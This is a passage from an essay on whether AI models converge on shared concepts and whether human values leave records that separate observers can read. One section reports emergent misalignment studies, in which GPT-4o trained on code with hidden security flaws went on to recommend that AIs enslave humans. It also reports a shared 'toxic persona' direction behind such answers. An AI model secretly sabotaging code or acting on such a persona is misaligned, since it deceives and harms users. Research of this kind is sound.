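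They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some models learn by predicting which things occur close together, and the similarity such a model ideally assigns to a and b is, up to a constant,

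log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If umbrellas and wet pavements each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all pairs. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the descriptions occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so a model trained on either will learn the same similarities.

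Colour comes close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues found that how often colours appear together in images, and how often colour words appear together in text, both produce roughly the arrangement of colours that humans perceive. But they give the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example with no such match, because its meaning is hard to photograph. Many of the concepts people would want an AI to respect are more like this than like colour.

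### How much of the agreement is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When 1,024 inputs are each represented by up to 8,192 numbers, CKA gives considerable similarity scores even if the numbers are random. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score by luck.

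To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and recomputed the best match many times. They then rescaled the real score s as

max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0],

where τ is a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on an overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian hypothesis after Plato's student.

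Two later papers dispute the "overall" part. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that the comparison changed two things at once, since shared neighbours are both local and independent of exact distances. They added a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into one connected network with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many links two models share. More capable models shared more links, even after correction. But when they gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between the models, the trend flattened. They argue that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how closely.

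However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also question the correction that removed the CKA trend. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this fall from features of the individual models, without knowing how well the models agreed. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. They consider global convergence an open question.

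### What happens with millions of pictures

The number of inputs matters more than any of these corrections. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test for one vision model and one language model with larger collections of pictures and captions. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or less than one shared neighbour in a hundred.

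In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may just be the few other photographs of vehicles, which any competent model will find. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match, even though both are reasonable.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer and therefore harder to agree on. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Models that take the same kind of input therefore do share fine distinctions, and the disagreement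 is between vision models and language models.

More detailed captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend did not continue for recent language models when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued with tests closer to text prediction.

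Models that learn from different senses agree that cars are a category and are more like lorries than cats. This agreement might be enough to locate alignment targets such as "human being" or "injury" inside an AI. It would be less useful for telling persuasion from manipulation, where the target would need to be exact.

### Translating without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model's representation can be turned into another's in practice, which neither similarity scores nor the translation theorem shows. They took two models that turn passages of text into embeddings and gave each a million passages that the other never received. They then trained a third network to translate between the two sets of embeddings without any matched pairs.

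Their method, vec2vec, converts embeddings from both models into a common format and back. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the network can't distinguish. An embedding translated into the other model's format and back must also match the original, and passages that were close together must stay close together. In an experiment with one pair of models, dropping either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy to zero.

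Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages by checking whether each translated embedding was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates. For translations among five text models, it was closest between 82% and 100% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that one model's concepts can be found from another's in practice, at least for text.

Translation was unreliable on medical records, which were very different from the training passages. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, were right between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

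Three of the five text models were built on BERT, an earlier language model. For pairs of these, Jha and colleagues could use one model's embeddings in the other's space without translation and still find the right passage at least 99% of the time. There is no reason to expect two models that learned the same concepts separately to number them in the same order, so these models presumably agree because they inherited their format from BERT. Pairs with different origins are better evidence, and most of those also translated well, though all of the models had learned from human text.

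### Individual features and random seeds

An alignment target would have to be a particular concept, not an entire embedding. Researchers often look for individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal state from a few "features" chosen from a long list. Many features have recognisable meanings, such as adverbs of frequency or abbreviations in legal citations.

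Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the numbers a network starts from. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with the best candidate in the other and counted a match if the two were similar enough. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features matched. For a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% matched. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and some of these features had clear meanings.

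Both autoencoders in a pair were reading the same model, so the disagreement comes from the autoencoders themselves. But the result is a serious problem for a plan that requires an engineer to look through an AI's concepts and pick one, since the list of concepts depends partly on chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and reached a more hopeful conclusion. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. This isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the models, autoencoders and matching rules differed. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable features contributed most to rebuilding GPT-2's internal state and predicting the next word. They tended to stand for phrases, grammatical roles and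 broader meanings, while the unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features differed individually between autoencoders, but together they covered much the same part of the space of internal states. In the same way, two surveyors might map one field using different axes, one running them north and east and the other along the hedges.

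Natural latents have a similar ambiguity, as the gear's speed and temperature showed, but the most useful features in GPT-2 seem to have a preferred division. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a concept such as harm is among the stable features of a current model.

### A shared direction for bad behaviour

Most of these comparisons involve objects, scenes or ordinary text. The most striking evidence about a moral concept came from an unintended effect of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The retrained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans or offering dangerous advice. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model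 never did. An open model from the Chinese company Alibaba showed a weaker form of the effect.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but didn't become harmful in general. The general harmfulness seen without this context apparently came from training on deception rather than on flawed code. This suggests that the model already had something that linked secretly sabotaging a user's code to other ways of treating people badly, and that training strengthened it.

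In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one open model on different kinds of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice or reckless financial tips. In one version, they computed the difference between the model's average internal state during harmful answers and during acceptable ones. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Removing it from other versions, including some trained on different bad advice, sharply reduced their harmful answers too, so the same direction played a similar role across different kinds of bad advice.

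All these versions began as the same model, so if they share a direction, it was probably there before their training diverged, just as the text models built on BERT shared a format. A shared direction therefore doesn't establish that separately trained models find the same concept of evil, or that the opposite direction is a concept of good. Evidence that different companies' models show the same behaviour is more independent, but it doesn't show that they represent that behaviour in the same way.

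The direction may also represent something other than a moral concept. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful training. They called the feature that best controlled the change a "toxic persona", and it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. On this account, the model had learned from human writing that people who do one kind of bad thing often do others, and training made it imitate such a person. That requires a model to know what villains are like in books and on the internet, which it could know very well while still being wrong about a harm that no writer has described.

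### When models state the same preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared what models say they want. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a score to every outcome. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

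where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal averages, the model chooses each half the time. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better, which means that their choices were more consistent, and the scores of more capable models also resembled one another more.

Models can converge on preferences that nobody intended or approved. Some of the shared preferences were ones their makers would reject. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that human lives were worth different amounts in different countries.

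It is also unclear how far such choices reveal stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the cultural preferences of leading models and found that the results changed considerably with the question format. A forced choice produces a ranking even when a model has no settled preference. Small biases that several models share, such as a tendency to favor certain phrases, could then look like shared values. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models is evidence against pure noise, but not against shared bias.

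Representing concepts as humans do might help a model learn human values, even if models don't converge on the same concepts on their own. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) collected people's moral ratings of 50 actions and their judgements of how similar the actions were. A simple learning program repeatedly chose one of ten actions, received the human rating as its reward, and used similarity judgements to guess the value of actions it hadn't tried. Programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned faster and chose fewer actions that people considered wrong. The result held for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness.

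For example, a robot that is told off for stealing sweets should avoid stealing a car without having to try it, but only if it represents the two acts as alike. Part of this result is almost inevitable, since people may judge two actions similar because both are wrong. In a preliminary simulation, Wynn and colleagues even built the ideal similarities from the moral scores. Still, the result gives a practical reason to care about shared concepts, because an AI that groups actions as people do needs fewer corrections and makes fewer harmful mistakes before it receives them.

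### Models that learned from the same people

Agreement between trained models is evidence about the world only if they reached it separately, rather than by copying, as the residents did with one test of the well. AI models almost certainly fail strong independence, the condition that rules out such copying. They learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, most of the large ones use the same basic design, and their training data reflects people's choices about what to write about, photograph and measure.

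The corrections used by Gröger and colleagues don't rule out agreement caused by shared training data. Shuffling captions shows how much agreement to expect between unrelated models, but two models that learned the same mistake from the same website will easily exceed that level.

The architecture alone may produce some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of different sizes and reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks and 0.612 between trained ones. Uncorrected CKA can be high for statistical reasons, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of architecture. Even so, a CKA of 0.6 is not by itself evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

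Shared mistakes are another sign of a common source, as they were with the test kits. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Some shared errors may come from misleading questions instead, but the models clearly can't be treated as independent evidence.

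Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a general explanation of why models agree. An animal's umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to humans, but they can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that the representations of any system, natural or artificial, depend on constraints such as its senses, goals, environment and energy supply, so two systems agree where their constraints overlap.

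According to the platonic hypothesis, differences between good models are imperfections that should shrink as the models improve. The umwelt hypothesis predicts that many differences will be systematic and useful. For example, Bosch and colleagues cite the finding that many vision models recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. They don't think a bee with a larger brain and more data would come to see the world as we do.

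On this account, current AI models agree with each other, and with human brains, because they all have a human umwelt. Their training images show human surroundings from human eye level, their categories are ones people have named, and many of their designs imitate features of the human brain. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the data, but people designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

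Philosophers have raised a related objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share a structure of meanings but finds no good reason to describe this as convergence on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to this inference and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to examine how models use their representations in tasks.

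Bosch and colleagues don't deny that some representations could be universal. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers carry very different information, but all can reveal an obstacle. The obstacle leaves separate records in sound, light and pressure, so animals that detect it through different senses come much closer to providing independent evidence than two language models do.

Agreement between models that comes only from learning the same human writing is less of a problem for someone who just wants to find a human concept inside an AI. An AI trained on human writing may well have a concept of kindness because the writers had one, and its makers could use that concept whether or not kindness is part of the structure of the world. But they could rely on it only as long as the AI's concepts continued to depend on human writing. An AI that learns mainly from its own experiments, or from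 instruments that people can't read, might replace those concepts with others that predict better. Further learning should preserve the agreement if it came from the world, but nothing ensures that it will survive if it came from the text.

### What a cleaner test would need

Researchers would have to vary what the models have in common to separate these two explanations. Bosch and colleagues call for comparing models with more varied designs, training goals and data, including data from senses such as smell and echolocation and from the surroundings of other species. If models with little in common still arrived at the same concept, a common source would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing untrained networks of the same designs would show how much agreement comes from the designs alone, and testing on large collections of inputs would show whether the trained models' agreement extends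 to fine distinctions.

Moral concepts need a different approach, because a model can't learn about human kindness from data without any humans in it. The models would need separate kinds of evidence about the same people. For pain, one model could learn from video of faces, another from heart rate and hormone levels, and a third from how people move and what they avoid, all without written descriptions or labels. Researchers could then try to translate between the models without matched pairs, as Jha and colleagues did for text, and check whether the same episodes stand out in all three. This would be like checking heartbeat, body heat and breath to find out whether Schrödinger's cat is alive.

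The test would be harder to design for fairness, which has no obvious physical signs. Researchers could train models from scratch on the writings of societies that had little contact, then check whether a direction that separates fair from unfair treatment in one model still does so after translation into another. The written record may be too small for this. Jha and colleagues' translator failed almost completely when it had only 10,000 passages from one of its two models, and it needed about 50,000 to work well. Training the models themselves would take far more text, and few societies left that much before they began reading one another's books.

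## Whether human values leave records that many observers can read

AI models and anthropologists both learn about human values from the records people leave when they talk, trade, quarrel and mourn. By Ollivier and colleagues' definition, values would count as objective only if many observers could access them, discover what they are without prior knowledge, and reach a consensus about them without prior agreement.

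How well human values meet these conditions depends on what we mean by "human values". We might mean one person's attitudes, such as Ann's attachment to her late father's watch, or the attitudes common across whole populations. We might also mean the things people value, such as health, promises and fair treatment. A doctor can assess Ann's health from her pulse, temperature or blood without knowing how much she cares about it.

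### Traces of what people care about

Suppose Ann values a watch. Her husband sees her wind it every night, her insurer knows she has insured it for more than it would sell for, a jeweller saw her keep it when she sold her jewellery, and her solicitor knows her will leaves it to her daughter. Each has separate evidence that she values it and doesn't need to ask the others. Societies leave far more evidence of what they value. Laws list what people will punish, wages for dangerous work show how much people need to be paid to do it, and graves show whom they mourned.

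Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this observation. When a robot arrives in a house, the people who live there have already arranged it largely as they want it, so the arrangement is evidence of their wishes. The algorithm considers possible sets of preferences r and works out how likely each one makes the present state s:

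P(s|r) = Σ P(h|r),

where the sum runs over every history h of human actions that could have ended in s. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses the example of a robot that can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet shows no wear, people have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too. In small simulated environments, Shah and colleagues could infer both what a robot should leave alone and how people like things organised.

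Trade produces especially consistent records. Chvykov points out that a barter market with 100 goods has about 10,000 exchange rates, but if the rates are consistent, 100 prices are enough to determine them all. If an apple trades for two eggs and an egg trades for three nuts, an apple should trade for six nuts, and traders can profit from any other rate. Real markets never become perfectly consistent, but anyone can learn roughly what an apple costs from any stall. However, prices are a poor guide to how much people value goods, since diamonds cost far more than water even though nobody would give up water before diamonds.

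Human values therefore meet the access condition fairly easily, even though people hide some of what they want. It is harder to say whether observers who read different records would reach the same conclusions.

### Seven rules in sixty societies

The best evidence that human values would leave records that many observers can read comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from ethnographies of 60 societies and found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours,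 of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, where stealing openly could win a person admiration because it showed dominance.

Some rules appeared much more often than others. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, helping family in 78%, helping one's group in 73%, reciprocity in 72%, deference in 58%, bravery in 53% and fair division in only 15%. A rule's absence from a society's records doesn't show that the society disapproved of it. The more paragraphs the archive held about a society, the more of the seven rules turned up.

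The near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because the coding rules made it more likely. An ethnographer's mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The property rule also covered not stealing "from your group at least", so a society could satisfy it while permitting theft from other groups.

The study includes a small test of whether separate observers read the same records the same way. Two of the authors coded the paragraphs, and a third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for fairness. Of the 207 paragraphs where the authors or the third reader saw fairness, both saw it in only 22. The third reader had counted ordinary sharing as fairness, while the authors counted only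 divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The readers never disagreed about whether a behaviour was good or bad. They resolved their other differences by discussion, which is a sensible way to do research but doesn't show that observers can reach consensus without prior agreement.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies. A program counted words associated with each rule in 9,653 paragraphs, and region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in how often those words appeared. The program found group loyalty in 90% of societies and fairness in 47%, but its word counts were a crude measure. In the original sample, it flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, while human readers had found 138, and only 110 paragraphs were in both sets. The larger study is therefore better evidence that regions resemble each other than that any particular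 rule is common.

Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counterexamples, which they think arise when the seven rules compete with each other. Some Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and the !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting. That explanation is plausible for the cattle raids, where bravery competes with respect for property, but less so for the !Kung, whose heroes were healers. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns more generally that ethnographic databases suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding.

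### Galton's problem

Sixty societies that agree may provide much less than sixty pieces of evidence. In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had inherited or borrowed their customs from one another. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem, and it is the same problem as in the town where 1,000 residents copied one test of the well.

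A standard formula shows how quickly such connections reduce the evidence. If n observations have an average correlation of r with one another, they determine an average about as precisely as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent observations. With 60 societies and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, and they acknowledge that it doesn't remove it. The ethnographers are another common source, since many of them had similar training and brought the same moral vocabulary to every society they described.

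How much this inheritance matters depends on what we want the agreement to show. If we want to know what humans value, it isn't a problem, because people who inherited their love for their children still love them. But if we want to know whether any minds that cooperate, including those with no human ancestors, would arrive at the same rules, all human societies together are closer to one independent case than to sixty. They share a species, a long childhood and a dependence on relatives.

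Other species provide somewhat more independent evidence. Curry and colleagues cite findings that many animals defer to whoever already holds a resource and that some primates object to unequal treatment. The psychologist Paul Bloom replied that rats and dogs also cooperate, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. Cooperation may therefore explain why some behaviour is common without explaining why people regard it as moral.

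### Where societies differ

Agreement is weaker when people have to choose between things they value. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues created an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing one of two groups. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion affected the strength of players' preferences but didn't reverse any of them.

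Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where players also cared less about sparing humans over pets. The method probably exaggerates these differences. Awad and colleagues standardised the scores before clustering, so a preference on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely. This kind of clustering will also divide almost any data into groups. But the differences aren't just noise, since countries culturally closer to the United States on a separate survey also tended to make choices more like those of American players. The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries.

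Different kinds of record can also conflict. In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed that cars should never choose between people by age, but most players did. An observer who read only official guidelines would reach a different conclusion about public values from one who read only the game's data.

Values also change while the records accumulate. The World Values Survey has run since 1981, and of 40 values measured repeatedly in 76 countries, 27 have diverged between countries. The spread between countries in acceptance of homosexuality has more than doubled. The share of Australians who consider obedience important in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. However, countries in the same region have become more alike, and the global divergence has slowed. Unlike pointer states, which stay the same while the environment records them, attitudes to obedience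 have changed so much within forty years that older and newer records do not match.

National averages also hide disagreement within countries. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used surveys from 81 countries to sort people into groups by their values. Differences within these groups were about a tenth as large as those within groups based on traits such as gender, income or ethnicity. This is partly inevitable, since the researchers deliberately grouped people with similar values. But the result suggests that observers who sampled people by income or ethnicity could all miss the main divisions, just as an observer who saw only the rows of the square of digits couldn't tell whether its columns matched.

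### What behaviour leaves open

Even one person's values can be hard to infer from what they do. Suppose Ann takes an umbrella on 73% of mornings. Economists often assume that people choose with some randomness but favour whatever seems better to them, so that

log[π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that Ann takes action a in situation s, Q(s,a) is how good she expects the action and its consequences to be, and the logarithm is natural. Her 73% corresponds to a difference of 1 in Q. Suppose carrying the umbrella lowers her comfort by 1 unit. If she thinks the chance of rain is 20%, getting wet must lower it by 10 units, because 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. If she thinks the chance is 50%, getting wet lowers it by only 4. She behaves the same way in both cases, so watching her on more mornings like these won't show how much she minds getting wet.

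*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this problem is general, because behaviour doesn't determine a unique combination of preferences, beliefs and patience unless the observer adds assumptions. Someone who knows which forecast Ann believed can work out how much she dislikes getting wet. Researchers studying tennis can instead assume that the server wants to win and infer what the server believes.

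*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to settle such cases. A man who always orders tea may like tea and choose what he likes, or he may prefer coffee and choose against his preference. We dismiss the second explanation because we know what people are like, but an observer who had never met a person couldn't.

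Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases are impossible to detect by watching. They consider a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but sometimes misperceives them. If option k really succeeds with probability μₖ, the person experiences success with probability

νₖ = uμₖ + v(1 − μₖ),

where u is the chance of seeing a success as a success and v is the chance of seeing a failure as one. Suppose Bob's two local cafés serve good coffee 80% and 40% of the time, but he mistakes a quarter of the good cups for bad ones. He then experiences good coffee 60% and 30% of the time. Carol judges coffee perfectly, but her cafés really do serve good cups only 60% and 30% of the time. If Bob and Carol start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their visits follow exactly the same probabilities forever.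 An observer who sees only the visits can do no better than guess which of them is biased.

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who intervenes can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer arranges a run of bad cups at the person's favourite café. An unbiased customer eventually stops going, while a strongly biased one keeps coming back. The test doesn't work on Bob, who already recognises every bad cup. It also disturbs the person, which reading redundant records is supposed to avoid. A customer who discovers the trick may behave differently afterwards.

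People who are still learning what they like are also hard to read. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose choices become nearly as good, on average, as the best available. In general, an observer can find out which action such a learner prefers in each situation, but not how the learner ranks the others. Even direct praise is ambiguous. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* cites evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations.

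People resolve many of these ambiguities because they already know a lot about other people. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tested a program that inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements around a simple map. Its inferences resembled those of human judges, who explained odd choices by false beliefs or strong temptations. The judges also recognised that a few actions often fitted several explanations.

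Of the three conditions, values do worst on discovery without prior knowledge. Someone can locate a chair from scattered light without knowing anything about chairs, but can't understand Ann's choices without knowing that people forget, hope and give in to temptation. Speech helps only those who know the language and can tell when a speaker is being polite. An AI trained on human writing has much of this knowledge, so it may understand people well. But if it agrees with its makers about what Ann wants, that is partly because it learned from people how to interpret her.

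Training an AI on people's comparisons of its answers has similar limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that these comparisons only partly determine the preferences inferred in training. The inferred preferences also depend on how engineers combine different people's judgements, and they are reliable only for the kinds of answers people compared.

### Kindness, love and humour

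In Chvykov's group of 100, kindness seems to be a property of a pair of people, unlike hair colour, which is a property of one person. Chvykov mentions a partial remedy for accents, which is to ask whether Bob has a British accent rather than whether he has an accent. He suspects that some properties can't be reworded this way. Kindness sometimes can, since Bob and Eve may both accept that Alice is kind to Bob and mean to Eve. That fact is objective, but it describes Alice's relationships rather than Alice alone.

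Disagreement about kindness could also be mostly noise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the variation in kindness ratings comes from real differences between the people rated, and the rest from independent quirks of the raters. The share of variation in an average of n ratings that reflects real differences is then

0.2n/(0.2n + 0.8).

One rating gives little information, but with 36 ratings the share reaches 90%. A village of 1,000 people could supply 27 separate groups of 36 raters, and the groups would largely agree about who is kind. So redundant records can exist even when individuals disagree, although Chvykov's example seems to suggest otherwise. But the calculation fails if everyone repeats the same gossip. It also misleads if Alice really treats Eve badly, because the average hides what matters most to Eve.

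Love and humour raise a different difficulty because, as a reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued, they may depend on how human minds work. Both leave plenty of records. Anyone can hear laughter, and letters, weddings, sacrifices and graves are all evidence of love. By the translation theorem, a mind that predicts these records as well as people do must contain whatever information each record reveals. But jokes seem to have little in common except their effect on listeners, so an AI would have to represent funniness as a fact about jokes and people together. A good enough model of people would let it do this.

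The reader's deeper worry was about how values develop. People decide what to value partly by reflecting, and the outcome depends on the kind of mind that reflects. Nobody has a record of how people would judge a situation that has never arisen, or what they would conclude after another century of thought. So an AI could match every existing record and still extend a concept like love in a way no human would.

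### Diamond, death, injury, consent and justice

No study has tested a range of concepts against all three conditions, but the available evidence allows a rough comparison of five possible targets. The table lists them from most to least promising.

| Concept | What separate observers can read | Where they are likely to disagree | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Hardness, density, crystal structure, effect on light | Almost nowhere | Data |
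| Death | Heartbeat, breathing, body heat, brain activity | Some patients on life support | Data for ordinary cases, judgement for borderline ones |
| Injury | Wounds, scans, loss of movement, signs of pain | Whether the injury was wrong | Data for the damage, mostly judgement for the wrong |
| Consent | Words, signatures, conduct | Whether the person was free and understood | Judgement |
| Justice | Laws, verdicts, protests | Which rule is just | Some data about fairness, judgement for the rest |

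Diamond is a common example in alignment because chemists can define it exactly, and instruments that measure different properties will identify the same stones. Death is nearly as clear, for the same reasons as with Schrödinger's cat. How people feel about death is less well documented. Bloom asks whether any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse and clearly expects the answer to be no, but the 60-society study didn't examine the question.

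Whether someone was injured is a separate question from whether injuring them was wrong. Bloom's intuition is that someone who punches a stranger in the face will have to answer for it anywhere in the world. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory instead predicts that people will condemn battery, approve of violence in self-defence or as punishment, and be neutral about some violence between rival groups. They said this prediction still needed testing. If it is correct, doctors everywhere could agree that a jaw was broken while their societies disagreed about whether breaking it was wrong.

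Consent is hard to infer from records because a threat can produce the same signature as a free choice. Extra copies of the contract don't help, since they all record the signature without the reasons for it. Witnesses to the negotiations, earlier messages and the person's later conduct provide more independent evidence, but an observer still needs some idea of how much pressure is too much. None of the cross-cultural studies measured agreement about that limit.

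There is some direct evidence about justice, and it is discouraging. Readers of the ethnographies disagreed about fairness. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more thought a three-to-one split of the earnings was fairer, while the other favoured an equal split. Both players knew all the facts, so more records wouldn't have made them agree.

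### Whether only the coarse content is shared

In most of these studies, people agree more about what is good than about how good it is. Awad and colleagues' clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how strongly societies held the seven rules or how they resolved conflicts between the rules, but their impression was that some societies put family before group and others put group before family. One tradition can contain both answers. The philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius said a son shouldn't report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

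Knowing only that several things are good settles surprisingly few choices. Suppose two options differ on d values, and each value is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the rest. The probability that one option is better on every count is

2 × (½)^d = 2^(1−d).

This chance is 1 in 2 with two values, but 1 in 64 with all seven of Curry and colleagues' rules. In the other 63 cases, somebody has to decide which rules matter more. Many everyday choices involve only one or two of the rules, so shared approval is more useful than these figures suggest. But it helps an AI least with difficult choices, where its makers would most want to know that it agreed with them.

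Some evidence suggests that people also agree on finer details. Curry and colleagues list an earlier survey in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offences. They broadly agreed about which acts to tolerate, how to rank them and how much punishment each deserved. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies, reports that moral concerns fall under the same five headings across cultures: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. People can share these headings and still disagree about which matters most.

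A forum essay, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that human values may vary along only a few dimensions, which would make them much easier to learn. A standard formula for learning from examples of behaviour implies that an AI would need at least 20 billion examples if values had 1,000 dimensions, but about 200 times fewer if they had ten. One commenter supported the idea with the finding that a single direction in a model's internal space can control many kinds of bad behaviour. Another replied that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but sending an alien one number would not explain elephants to it. The direction is simple only because the rest of the model already contains the information about elephants.

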